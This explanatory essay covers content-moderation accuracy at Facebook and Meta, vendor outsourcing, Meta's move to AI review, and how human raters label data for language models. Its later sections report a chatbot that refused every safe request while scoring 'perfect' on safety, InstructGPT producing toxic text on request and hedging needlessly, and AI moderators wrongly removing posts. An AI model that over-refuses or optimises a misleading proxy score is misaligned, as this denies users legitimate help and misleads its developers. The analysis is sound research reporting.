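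Having to choose a reason for each removal could also make it safer to leave a post up. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a post breaks a rule and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that he will choose the right reason. He would be marked correct 36 per cent of the time if he deleted it and 40 per cent of the time if he left it up. If he cared only about his score, he would leave up a post he thought probably broke the rules. Auditors could have avoided this by scoring the decision and the reason separately.

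### The error rates Facebook gave the public

In a note published in November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, "depending on the type of content". The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released a copy of the note among its correspondence.

Barrett quotes this figure without the words about the type of content. He then applies a 10 per cent error rate to the three million items that users and software flagged each day, which gives 300,000 mistakes a day. Zuckerberg wrote in his note that moderators reviewed "more than two million" items a day, which would give about 200,000 mistakes at the same rate. Both totals are estimates that assume the same error rate for all content. Zuckerberg may have meant that moderators were wrong more than a tenth of the time only on difficult subjects such as hate speech, in which case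 the overall rate could have been lower. He also didn't say whether a correct removal for the wrong reason counted as a mistake.

Zuckerberg's figure roughly matches the scores at Phoenix, where auditors disagreed with about 8 to 15 per cent of decisions. It may well have come from the same kind of audit, in which case it would have the same weakness. Zuckerberg wrote that the vast majority of Facebook's mistakes were errors in enforcing its policies, and that few came from disagreements about what the policies should be. An audit that treats Facebook's reading of its rules as the right answer would find mostly enforcement errors, however good or bad the rules were.

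In the first quarter of 2019, after appeals, Facebook restored more than 80,000 posts that it had wrongly removed as harassment, according to Fox News (2019). This is a minimum count of moderation errors, because it excludes wrongful removals that nobody appealed and harassment that moderators wrongly left up.

Meta committed to measuring and reporting the accuracy of its decisions in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* (2022). In December 2024 Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, told reporters that its error rates were still too high, according to Slashdot's *Meta Says It's Mistakenly Moderating Too Much*. A year later, Meta was publishing its precision, the share of the posts it acted on that had broken its rules. Precision was above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in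 policy enforcement mistakes*.

These figures resemble Zuckerberg's one in ten, but they don't show that Meta had failed to improve. They include removals by software and leave out posts that Meta should have removed but didn't. Meta could raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases.

Meta's method is better than the Phoenix audit in some ways. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company reports a range to allow for sampling error and may have two people review the same post, with a third to settle any disagreement. But the reviewers still judge posts by Meta's reading of its own rules, which can change. In the enforcement report that gave the two precision figures, quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta said it had measured more harmful material in several categories largely because changes to reviewers' training and working methods had affected how they labelled the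 samples. The measured increase might therefore not reflect any change in the posts themselves.

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at Meta's scale. In its opinion on cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review, the Oversight Board put Meta's enforcement attempts at about 100 million a day. Software must have made most of them. If 99 per cent were correct, Meta would still make a million mistakes a day.

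### Why Facebook needed a score

Without a common measure, Facebook would have had to rely on each vendor's own account of its work, or wait for users and journalists to complain. It couldn't have known whether a new training course had helped, or which site most needed one. Barrett, who wants Facebook to stop outsourcing moderation altogether, still calls internal auditing a good idea.

The score was also much more reliable for sites than for individuals. Phoenix had about 1,000 moderators, so at 55 posts each, auditors would have checked about 55,000 decisions a week. Even if Facebook rechecked only a tenth of those, chance would rarely move the site's score by a full percentage point. A site that stayed at 92 almost certainly agreed with Facebook less often than one that stayed at 95, so Facebook was right to ask why.

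The outside experts who recommended publishing accuracy rates also thought the audit was well designed "if executed as described", according to Plumb's (2019) summary for Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. Facebook had set up the group of seven measurement specialists, chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2019). The group had seen confidential descriptions of Facebook's procedures but no user data. Most of the complaints from Phoenix and Tampa are about how people carried out the audit, which the experts couldn't judge.

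Comparing sites fairly also requires equally strict auditors. The auditors in Phoenix worked for Cognizant, which had a target to meet. A vendor with a target can raise its score by training moderators better or by letting auditors give points back more easily, and Facebook could distinguish the two only through its own rechecks.

The sample posts with known answers that might have exposed the missing Öcalan exception would have been useful here too. If Facebook's policy team had decided a few hundred posts each month and mixed them into the queues at every site, the company could have compared vendors without relying on their auditors. It would also have learned how often moderators decided as the policy team wanted, which the accuracy score didn't measure. The team would have had to keep choosing new posts, including some that fitted a rule's wording but not its purpose. Deciding them would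 have taken time from people who were already slow to answer moderators' questions.

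## Was outsourcing the cause? Roberts, Gillespie and Meta's move to AI review

Many of the failures described so far happened inside vendors. Cognizant's managers held back questions, CPL's trainers taught rules that Facebook later disowned, and auditors worked for the firms they were scoring. Some of Facebook's own staff questioned the use of outsiders, including a product manager who, according to Barrett, asked on an internal message board in early 2019 why the company would "contract out work that's obviously vital to the health of this company". But Facebook wrote the yes-or-no tests and lost the Öcalan exception on its own.

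Three researchers and Facebook have each blamed something different. Since 2018 the company has changed its moderation enough to allow at least a rough test of their explanations.

### Roberts and the organisation of the work

Sarah T. Roberts began studying moderators in 2010, after reading a newspaper report about workers in Iowa who screened photos and videos for internet companies. For *Behind the Screen* (2019), she interviewed contract moderators at a large Silicon Valley company, people at smaller firms that looked after clients' websites and social media pages, and five workers in Manila. She gave them all pseudonyms and called the Silicon Valley company MegaTech.

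Roberts found moderators working in-house, at boutique agencies, in call centres, and on websites that paid them by the piece. Moderators who worked in-house weren't necessarily employed by the company. MegaTech's worked at its headquarters, but a staffing firm employed them on fixed-term contracts.

One moderator, whom Roberts calls Max Breen, told her that MegaTech had very specific internal policies and kept them private so users couldn't get around them. Moderators met every week with the permanent staff responsible for policy. Breen was upset that blackface didn't count as hate speech by default and said so at several of these meetings. The policy staff always let him speak but never changed the rule.

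Nobody in Phoenix had that kind of access. Roberts's broader argument is that companies depend on moderators' knowledge of language and culture but give them the pay and status of temporary workers, so what they know has little effect on policy. Breen's story fits this argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the policy staff understood him and disagreed about what the rule should cover. If so, permanent employees might also have failed to persuade them.

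*The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (Jacobin, 2019), a review of Roberts's book, recounts her memories of the early web. Moderators of discussion groups and online games belonged to the communities they moderated, and the other members knew and respected them. Facebook's first moderators were in a similar position because they had a lot in common with its early users. Moderators in Manila, by contrast, had to learn what offended people in countries they might never have visited.

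Roberts told BuzzFeed News that when a factory collapses in Bangladesh, a company like H&M or Walmart can reasonably claim it didn't know the factory made its clothes, because its supply chain is so convoluted. She had no evidence that social media companies had set up such a structure on purpose, but thought they could have foreseen the problems. The following year, she told Barrett that outsourcing was "a way to achieve plausible deniability", which sounds more like a motive. Willner's recollection that Facebook wanted lower costs and more flexibility is better evidence of why it hired vendors. Still, a company that outsources to save money can later blame the vendor. When Facebook learned of an office where moderators approved posts they couldn't read, it suggested that midlevel managers at the vendor were responsible.

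The comparison with clothing only partly works. A clothing company may not know which factory sewed a shirt, but Facebook's moderators used its own software, and its employees rechecked some of their decisions. Facebook could therefore see that a moderator in Phoenix had left up a picture of someone being choked, but it couldn't easily see that a team leader had told him to check whether the fingers dented the skin.

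### Gillespie, Caplan and unclear policy

Tarleton Gillespie, who studies online platforms at Microsoft Research, puts more of the blame on headquarters. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), he quotes a member of YouTube's content policy team who would have liked moderation to be as simple as turning the lights on and off and sweeping the floors, "but there are always the edge cases". Gillespie thinks companies underestimate how much of the work is edge cases. A policy team can't list them in advance, and often doesn't know what it wants until one turns up.

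He told BuzzFeed News that Facebook had two problems. It had grown so fast that it had focused on hiring as many people as possible, and was only now working out how to send them clear, current guidance. It also pretended that its policies were clear at the top and were only hard to pass down. "The policies aren't clear at the top," he said, adding that users keep surprising moderators.

One chapter of Gillespie's book is about breastfeeding. In December 2008, women protested outside Facebook's offices over its removal of photographs that showed too much of a mother's breast. This was more than a year before Facebook outsourced moderation, so no vendor had misread the rule. Facebook's own staff had to decide whether a breastfeeding picture counted as nudity, and the company didn't fully accept visible nipples in these pictures until the mid-2010s.

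The photograph from Vietnam is another example. Reuters reported in 2016 that Facebook's trainers had already used it to teach moderators what to remove, because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without consent. The moderators who deleted it were carrying out a considered decision by Facebook, which reversed it when the public objected.

In *Content or Context Moderation?* (2018), Robyn Caplan, then a researcher at the institute Data & Society, used interviews with people at ten platforms to compare companies of different sizes. She called small operations such as Vimeo and Medium "artisanal". Their teams, which ranged from a handful of people to about 200, could discuss difficult posts and consider their context. Reddit and Wikipedia relied on volunteers, who made and enforced many of their own rules within limits set by the company or foundation. Facebook and YouTube were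 "industrial", with thousands of reviewers working from detailed rules. Someone from Facebook told her that the company's operation was more like a Toyota factory than a courtroom.

Caplan's interviews suggest that companies give up context for consistency as they grow. If so, outsourcing and rigid rules could both result from size, and ending outsourcing wouldn't necessarily end the rigid rules. Her study can't separate the effects of size from those of outsourcing, though, because the industrial companies also outsourced most heavily.

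### Facebook's own account

Facebook attributed its moderation mistakes to scale. In a February 2017 essay, which Barrett quotes, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the complexity of the issues had "outstripped our existing processes for governing the community". He said moderators were misclassifying hate speech in political debates in both directions. He also thought some tragedies, including live-streamed suicides, might have been prevented if someone had reported them sooner. Two years later a spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that Facebook's rules had to change as society did, and that the company was constantly working to communicate them efficiently. On this view, better tools and more staff should gradually reduce the mistakes.

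Facebook did add moderators. By Barrett's count, it had one for every million users in 2013, one for every 377,777 in 2016 and one for every 160,000 in 2020. But the confusion over XXXTentacion and John McCain came after most of that increase. More moderators meant more time for each post, but also more people who had to learn each rule change. Barrett objects that Facebook chose to pursue constant growth, so it can't treat the size of the problem as outside its control.

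Roberts, Gillespie, Caplan and Facebook give accounts that imply different results if Facebook had changed how it employed or instructed moderators, though none of them set out formal predictions.

| Whose account | Main source of trouble | If Facebook had employed moderators itself | If it had kept vendors but communicated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Insecure workers, far from the people who write policy | Fewer misreadings, and moderators' knowledge would reach the policy team | Some improvement, but moderators would still have little influence |
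| Gillespie | Policies that headquarters hasn't settled, and users who keep surprising it | Vendors' misreadings would end, but the disputed cases would remain | Faster answers, except where Facebook hadn't made up its mind |
| Caplan | Size, which pushes a company towards consistency | Little change while thousands of people worked from one rulebook | More consistency, but no more attention to context |
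| Facebook | Volume, and rules that keep changing | No particular gain, and slower hiring | Steady improvement |

### Changes from 2018 to 2021

In April 2018, Facebook published fuller Community Standards and began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts, starting with nudity, hate speech and graphic violence. These changes helped users, but moderators already had the longer internal version of the standards. When XXXTentacion died two months later, and McCain two months after that, moderators still didn't know what to do.

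The McCain case allows a rough division of the blame. Cognizant's managers waited about a week, until after his funeral, to ask about "premature death", and Facebook took a few months to define it. Facebook may have given an informal answer sooner, but the longer delay was probably its own, as Gillespie would expect, since nobody there seems to have decided what the term meant. A moderator who could ask Facebook directly could have saved the week, but she would still have had to wait for Facebook to decide.

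The channel Facebook set up in 2019 for moderators' suggestions was closer to what Roberts's account calls for. BuzzFeed News couldn't tell whether it would work, and Facebook doesn't seem to have published how many suggestions it received or accepted. Breen's weekly meetings at MegaTech are a reason for doubt, because they were a better channel and didn't change the rule.

In October 2019 Cognizant announced that it would stop reviewing objectionable content for its clients, because the work didn't fit its strategy. The decision affected about 6,000 jobs worldwide, and its contracts for Facebook in Phoenix and Tampa ended in early 2020. Cognizant also promised $5 million for research into automating moderation. Facebook moved work to other vendors, including a site in Texas run by Genpact.

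Some of the same complaints continued elsewhere after Cognizant left, which suggests that the problem was more than one bad vendor. By Joshua Sklar's account, Accenture's managers in Austin also discouraged moderators from contacting Facebook, and in 2021 reviewers still didn't know about the Öcalan exception. But replacing one vendor with another doesn't test Roberts's argument, which is about outsourcing itself rather than any one firm. Replacing Cognizant also meant dismissing people who had spent up to two years learning Facebook's rules.

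Following Barrett's recommendations would have been a better test. He wanted Facebook to hire moderators as employees, double their number to give them more time for each post, and put one senior official in charge of both writing and enforcing the rules. Facebook had about 45,000 employees in 2020, so taking on 30,000 moderators would have increased its staff by two thirds. Facebook didn't do this, and in 2021 Accenture still supplied more than a third of its reviewers.

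The pandemic produced a small, unplanned trial. In March 2020 Facebook sent its moderators home and gave the most sensitive posts, including those about suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, to some of its full-time employees. It left much of the rest to software, which Zuckerberg admitted would take down things it shouldn't. According to Barrett, the software soon began flagging posts by volunteers making masks for doctors and nurses.

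Barrett thought Facebook should treat the episode as a pilot project for ending outsourcing. Facebook's enforcement figures show that it removed only about half as many posts about suicide and self-harm that spring as in the previous quarter, which the company blamed on a shortage of reviewers. The figures are some evidence of how many posts the substitutes could get through, but not of whether employees understood the rules better than vendors' moderators, which Facebook would have needed to measure.

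The Oversight Board's recommendations are another way to judge Gillespie's argument, because the Board questions Meta directly and doesn't deal with vendors. In one of its first decisions, in January 2021, the Board asked Facebook to explain to users what "praise", "support" and "representation" of dangerous organisations meant. Moderators had been removing posts on those grounds for years. In the Öcalan case, the Board decided that Facebook's idea of support was itself too loose, which no change to the vendors' contracts could have fixed.

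By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of them. The figure combines changes Meta had promised to make with ones it had only promised to consider, so it doesn't show how many rules became clearer.

### Meta replaces vendors with software

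Meta first reduced how much it moderated. In January 2025 it said that its software would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and that it would rely more on users' reports for the rest. That spring, in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta claimed to have halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, although looking for fewer minor violations would in itself reduce mistakes.

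Meta was also starting to use large language models to enforce its rules. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the models took posts out of the review queue when the company was confident that they broke no rule, which gave human reviewers more time for the rest. Meta said the models were beginning to do better than human reviewers in some policy areas (WYSU, 2025).

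On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would cut back on outside moderators from firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) said that it would deploy its new AI systems "over the next few years", each one only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) added that the company's experts would still write the policies, and that "the only thing changing" was how Meta enforced them.

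Most of Meta's early results were about fraud. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal users' login details that no review team had caught. Another cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent. A third found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Questions like these usually have a right answer, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity. Neither announcement gave results for hate speech or bullying, where Facebook had found it hardest to turn its purpose into a yes-or-no test.

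The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over half of the review requests that would have gone to people. Other outlets summarise the report differently. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, writes that Meta wanted the models to handle 90 per cent of review by the end of 2026. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the goal of about 90 per cent applied only to some types of content. The Decoder also dates the first half of the change to 2025, while the others describe it as the situation in June 2026.

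Hutchinson's headline is also misleading because a share of review tasks isn't a share of staff. The figures leave out the many decisions Meta's older software was already making without a human reviewer.

The Financial Times's sources said that Meta was moving to AI review mainly to save billions of dollars and help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied this and said the models were better. Facebook had outsourced moderation to vendors in 2010 partly to save money, and the vendors were now the first to lose the work, since Meta could simply not renew their contracts.

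### What 13 per cent fewer mistakes means

Meta told the Financial Times that, in tests, the models made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Neither figure had been in its March announcements. Meta repeated both in November, describing them as averages, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026).

The gain is modest if the claim refers to wrongful removals. Suppose human reviewers remove 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly. The models would wrongly remove 8.7 posts and correctly remove 99, so about 92 per cent of their removals would be right instead of 90. At Meta's scale, even this would spare many users a wrongful removal.

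A fall in total mistakes can also hide a rise on some subjects. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 70 of them on simple subjects such as nudity and 30 on subjects that depend on context, such as satire and hate speech. If the models cut the 70 to 42 but raise the 30 to 45, they make 87 mistakes, which is 13 per cent fewer overall but 50 per cent more on the subjects that depend on context. These numbers are invented, but Meta hasn't published the breakdown by subject and language that would rule out a similar pattern.

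To count the models' mistakes, Meta compares their decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", according to its March description of the tests. These reviewers are a better reference than an auditor who works for the vendor being scored, but the comparison still measures agreement, so a model that copies the reviewers' shared misreading of a policy will score well.

The models may have learned such misreadings from vendors. According to heise online, Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Appeals are a sensible choice because a second reviewer has already looked at the post, but BuzzFeed News described the people who handled them in 2019 as outsourced too, and in the Öcalan case a second reviewer upheld the first one's mistake. A model trained on decisions like that would learn to delete posts that Facebook's own policy allowed, and could keep applying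 vendors' interpretations after their contracts ended.

How much this matters depends on how Meta combines the old decisions with its written rules. If a model mostly follows the current text, a new rule can override many old habits. If it mostly imitates reviewers, the new rule may have little effect until Meta collects new examples. Meta doesn't explain how it combines the two in either of its March announcements, but it does promise to monitor each model and correct it quickly.

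Meta had been using Google's Gemini for some of this work, and the Financial Times reported that Meta had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Like replacing Cognizant with Genpact, this switch keeps the rules the same but may change how they are interpreted, so Meta would have to repeat its tests afterwards.

### Employees' accounts

Employees' accounts were less favourable than Meta's averages. According to The Decoder, one insider said in June that the models were still removing harmless posts or quietly hiding them from other users, and that there wasn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout. Others complained that Meta had too few ways to measure performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

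In November, employees told the Guardian that the models often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Dupré reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with two thirds or even half of their former staff. One person had tried several times to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case, even for users who knew someone at Meta.

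These accounts come from a few anonymous people at a company that was cutting jobs, and include no error rates. Moderators had also complained about lost nuance when vendors did the work. The complaint about missing teams is more specific to 2026. Under the old system, a question could wait in a spreadsheet for months, but someone at Facebook was at least supposed to answer it.

In March, Meta promised that people would make the final decision when users appealed the loss of an account. But in July Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who had lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Both could be true if an AI system handles the early stages of an appeal and many users never get past it. The Oversight Board has agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

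Meta's published accuracy figures for enforcement were nearly unchanged on Facebook and improved by several points on Instagram. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91 per cent of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. The Post Millennial reported that the figures for the third quarter of 2025 were above 90 and above 87 per cent. If the models had been making far more wrongful removals across the board than the people they replaced, these figures should have fallen.

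Meta's figures can't show what happened to posts that needed context, because Meta gives one worldwide figure for each platform. To estimate how much harmful content it misses, Meta labels a sample and calculates prevalence, the share of views or content that breaks a rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credited language models with the drop.

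This may be a real success, though Meta had also changed how it measured prevalence. In its March integrity report, Meta said AI would help with the measurement from the next report onwards. Better training for the people who label the samples had already raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). If similar models now remove posts and help label the samples, a post that both misjudge could be left out of the figures. Meta could check this by having people label part of every sample without seeing the model's answer.

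### Which explanation fits

If vendors were the main cause of policy drift, removing them should have ended most of it. Meta's change is not a clean test, because the company was also cutting its own staff and had loosened its rules and narrowed its searches the year before. Roberts also never proposed replacing moderators with software. She objected that the people who understood the posts had no influence over policy. Replacing them with a model trained on their decisions keeps some of their knowledge but removes anyone who could argue, as Breen did, that a rule is wrong.

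Facebook's account gains some support because Meta can give every copy of a model a corrected instruction at once, without slide decks or a chain of managers. After Burt Reynolds died, such a correction might have saved moderators days of deleting a picture that Facebook had already decided to allow. The same uniformity also makes a technical fault spread quickly. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

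However, the change would not have told moderators whether an 81-year-old's death was premature. So Gillespie's explanation holds up best for cases like this one, where the policy team hasn't decided what it wants. At Cognizant, the word "premature" started an argument in the office, which was a sign that the rule was unclear. A model would probably have applied one answer to every post. Meta would have to look for the problem, perhaps by giving the model the same post with slightly different instructions and sending the post to the policy team if the answer changed.

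In March, four co-chairs of the Oversight Board welcomed the prospect that AI review would bring fewer wrongful removals, better coverage of neglected languages and less distressing work for people (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models performed in different cultures and conflict zones. Results for each language would also have let outsiders directly check what employees told the Guardian in November.

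## Documented cases from AI behaviour labelling

Companies that build language models were paying people to label text and grade answers, often through vendors, several years before Meta began handing moderation to such models. Some of the instructions given to these workers have become public through research papers, leaks and workers' testimony. Much less is known publicly about this work than about Facebook's moderation, and no case traces a single rule from its writers, through a vendor, to a rater's decision. But several cases document one of these steps in enough detail to tell what went wrong there.

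### One vendor in both trades

Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, moderated Facebook content in Nairobi and labelled text in Kenya for OpenAI. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, describes the OpenAI project based on interviews with four workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many of them describing sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. About three dozen workers labelled them under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI used the labels to train software that detects such text, and later built the software into ChatGPT. The workers classified passages, much as moderators classify posts, rather than grading a chatbot's answers.

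Sama ran the project much as Cognizant ran moderation in Phoenix. Quality analysts rechecked the labels, and workers earned commission for meeting accuracy and speed targets. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay. Facebook made a similar statement about quotas.

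Content moderators and AI labellers also organised together. According to TIME, Richard Mathenge, who had labelled text for OpenAI at Sama, later joined about 150 African AI workers in voting to found the African Content Moderators Union.

Sama cancelled its OpenAI work in February 2022, eight months early. In January 2023 it announced that it would also stop doing content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. Each time, the client lost workers who had learned its rules, as Facebook had when Cognizant left.

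### Questions and orders

In March 2022 a Sama worker was labelling an explicit story that began with a rape, but the victim later seemed to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document where she asked contains no reply, though someone may have answered her elsewhere. OpenAI declined to comment. If nobody did answer, she had to decide herself, and her guess would have helped train the software to recognise sexual violence.

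Raters had better access to OpenAI's researchers when they worked on InstructGPT, an early model trained on people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to make communication easier. Facebook couldn't have given 15,000 moderators this kind of access, but Sama's team for OpenAI was no bigger than InstructGPT's.

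OpenAI and Sama also disagreed about what OpenAI had ordered. In February 2022 Sama began a pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered a first batch of 1,400. A billing document that Perrigo saw listed some of them as C4, OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse.

Sama said the original agreement hadn't mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI had sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories after work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted C4 images and called the episode a miscommunication. It also said it couldn't confirm what the files contained because it hadn't opened them. Sama dismissed employees who it said hadn't vetted the request properly.

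If Sama's account is right, the later instructions conflicted with the agreement, and its staff followed the newer version. If OpenAI's is right, Sama's staff may have mistaken a mention of the category for a request for it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the text of the instructions. Either way, the mistake came to light within weeks because Sama's team in East Africa raised it with their executives. They had an unusually clear reason to object, since some of the images were illegal. A worker who only thinks that a label makes little sense has a much weaker basis for objecting.

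### What InstructGPT's raters put first

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful or false. OpenAI told the raters who produced the training data to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues explained that "this is what we really care about".

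Suppose a user asked for a leaflet claiming that a safe vaccine causes infertility. Under OpenAI's training instructions, a rater should have preferred the most persuasive leaflet, but under its evaluation instructions, a rater should usually have marked that leaflet down.

OpenAI knowingly trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. Putting harmlessness first would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, and the researchers left that for later work. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3, the older model it was based on. Helpfulness was a poor proxy for what OpenAI wanted in these cases, and the raters weren't to blame.

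OpenAI's instruction to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about uncertainty, probably had the unintended effect of teaching InstructGPT to hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several factors that might matter, though the question didn't need a hedged answer. The researchers suspected that raters had tended to reward hedging and that the reward model had picked this up. Hedging is easy to see in an answer, but it is harder to tell whether the question calls for it.

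Like Dave Willner at Facebook, the researchers found that some words were too hard for raters to apply. At first they had raters mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use the answer. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

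The instructions didn't reduce everything to visible features, though. In the final evaluation, raters could still prefer a less truthful or less harmless answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly worse in the other respects, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This gave them a purpose to guide their judgement when the rules didn't settle a case, something Facebook's moderators mostly lacked.

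OpenAI amended the labelling instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent. An amendment changes how raters label later answers, but existing labels still follow the old wording. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a later OpenAI paper, that training a chatbot with a reward model built on outdated safety data made it refuse too many harmless requests. The outdated Workplace post caused a similar problem, but here the data still reflected the old instructions after raters had stopped using them.

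### A phone number and the word "diverse"

In one of OpenAI's experiments, raters ranked replies to users who had written about harming themselves. Some preferred replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues cite this as an example of raters having to rely on their own biases when instructions are not specific enough.

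The raters probably meant well, since a reply with a phone number looks more useful than one without, and an American rater may not stop to ask where the user lives. OpenAI had anticipated this kind of mistake in its instructions for evaluating InstructGPT, which warned raters that "the president" didn't necessarily mean the American president. But a general warning is easy to overlook when an answer seems kind and practical. A specific rule, such as preferring a local number or an offer to find one, would have prevented the mistake. Correcting the labels afterwards often means collecting them again, which is slow and expensive.

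The second gap did more damage. OpenAI asked experienced raters to collect four answers to each request, score them from 1 to 7, and make the answers "diverse". Some requests were for harmful material, so the best answer was a refusal. Others were safe but sounded risky, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence. For these, OpenAI wanted some refusals with low scores, so that the reward model would learn not to favour refusing such requests.

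The instructions didn't say how often raters should include a refusal of a safe request, and raters did so for only about a third of the safe requests. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals with good scores as refusals with bad ones. The first chatbot OpenAI trained on this data got a "perfect" score for safety but refused every safe request in the researchers' test.

Every individual label could have been correct. A rater who collected four different answers to a safe request, none of them a refusal, had followed the instruction literally. Auditors who rechecked a sample of labels, as Cognizant's did, would have found no errors, because the problem was the mix of labels. The safety score was also misleading, because a chatbot that refuses everything never says anything dangerous. The safety data made up just 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, and the researchers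 noticed the problem only after training the model.

The researchers repaired the data by replacing one of the poor answers to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. In a later test with human evaluators, the resulting model still refused about 15 per cent of safe requests, compared with about 2 per cent for a model trained only to be helpful.

The researchers audited a sample of labels every week, partly to find gaps in the instructions, which the Phoenix audits were not meant to do. They also kept explaining "diverse" with concrete examples. The audits didn't catch the missing refusals in time, but they gave the researchers a regular reason to change the instructions.

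The paper names no vendor, so it is evidence only about what happened between OpenAI's instructions and the raters. The researchers also had a reason to stress the drawbacks of human labelling, because they were proposing an alternative. In their method, another AI model answers yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or a judgemental remark, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. They had found that models handled narrow questions better than a whole policy at once, as Facebook had found with its moderators.

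With this method, the chatbot refused about 3 per cent of safe requests, but it gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the one trained on human labels. The method depends heavily on which model answers the questions. The largest model agreed with the researchers' own labels about 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest only 44 per cent. People and software also disagreed about which requests were safe. When the software classed a request as one the chatbot should answer, the human label matched 85 per cent of the time.

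### Rating answers on unfamiliar subjects

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip a task if they lacked the expertise to judge it. In 2023, Google instructed the contractors rating Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to rely on their existing knowledge or a "quick web search", adding in its guidelines, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One training example was an answer about the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

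OnLabor (2023), a labour-law blog that summarised Bloomberg's report, notes that the advice about fact-checking applied to ratings of how helpful an answer was. Google may have checked accuracy in other ways. But an answer that gives the wrong dose isn't helpful, however clear it is, so the guidelines asked raters to judge helpfulness by a proxy that left out accuracy, one of its most important parts. The raters also complained of tight deadlines and poor training. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quotes one contractor as saying that people "don't know what's going on".

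Google replied that raters used a sliding scale to give more precise feedback for improving its models. A finer scale records a rater's opinion more precisely without making that opinion better informed.

In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported on a change in Google's instructions to GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors rated Gemini's answers. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions. Under the old one, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new one, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know. They could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful material that required special consent forms.

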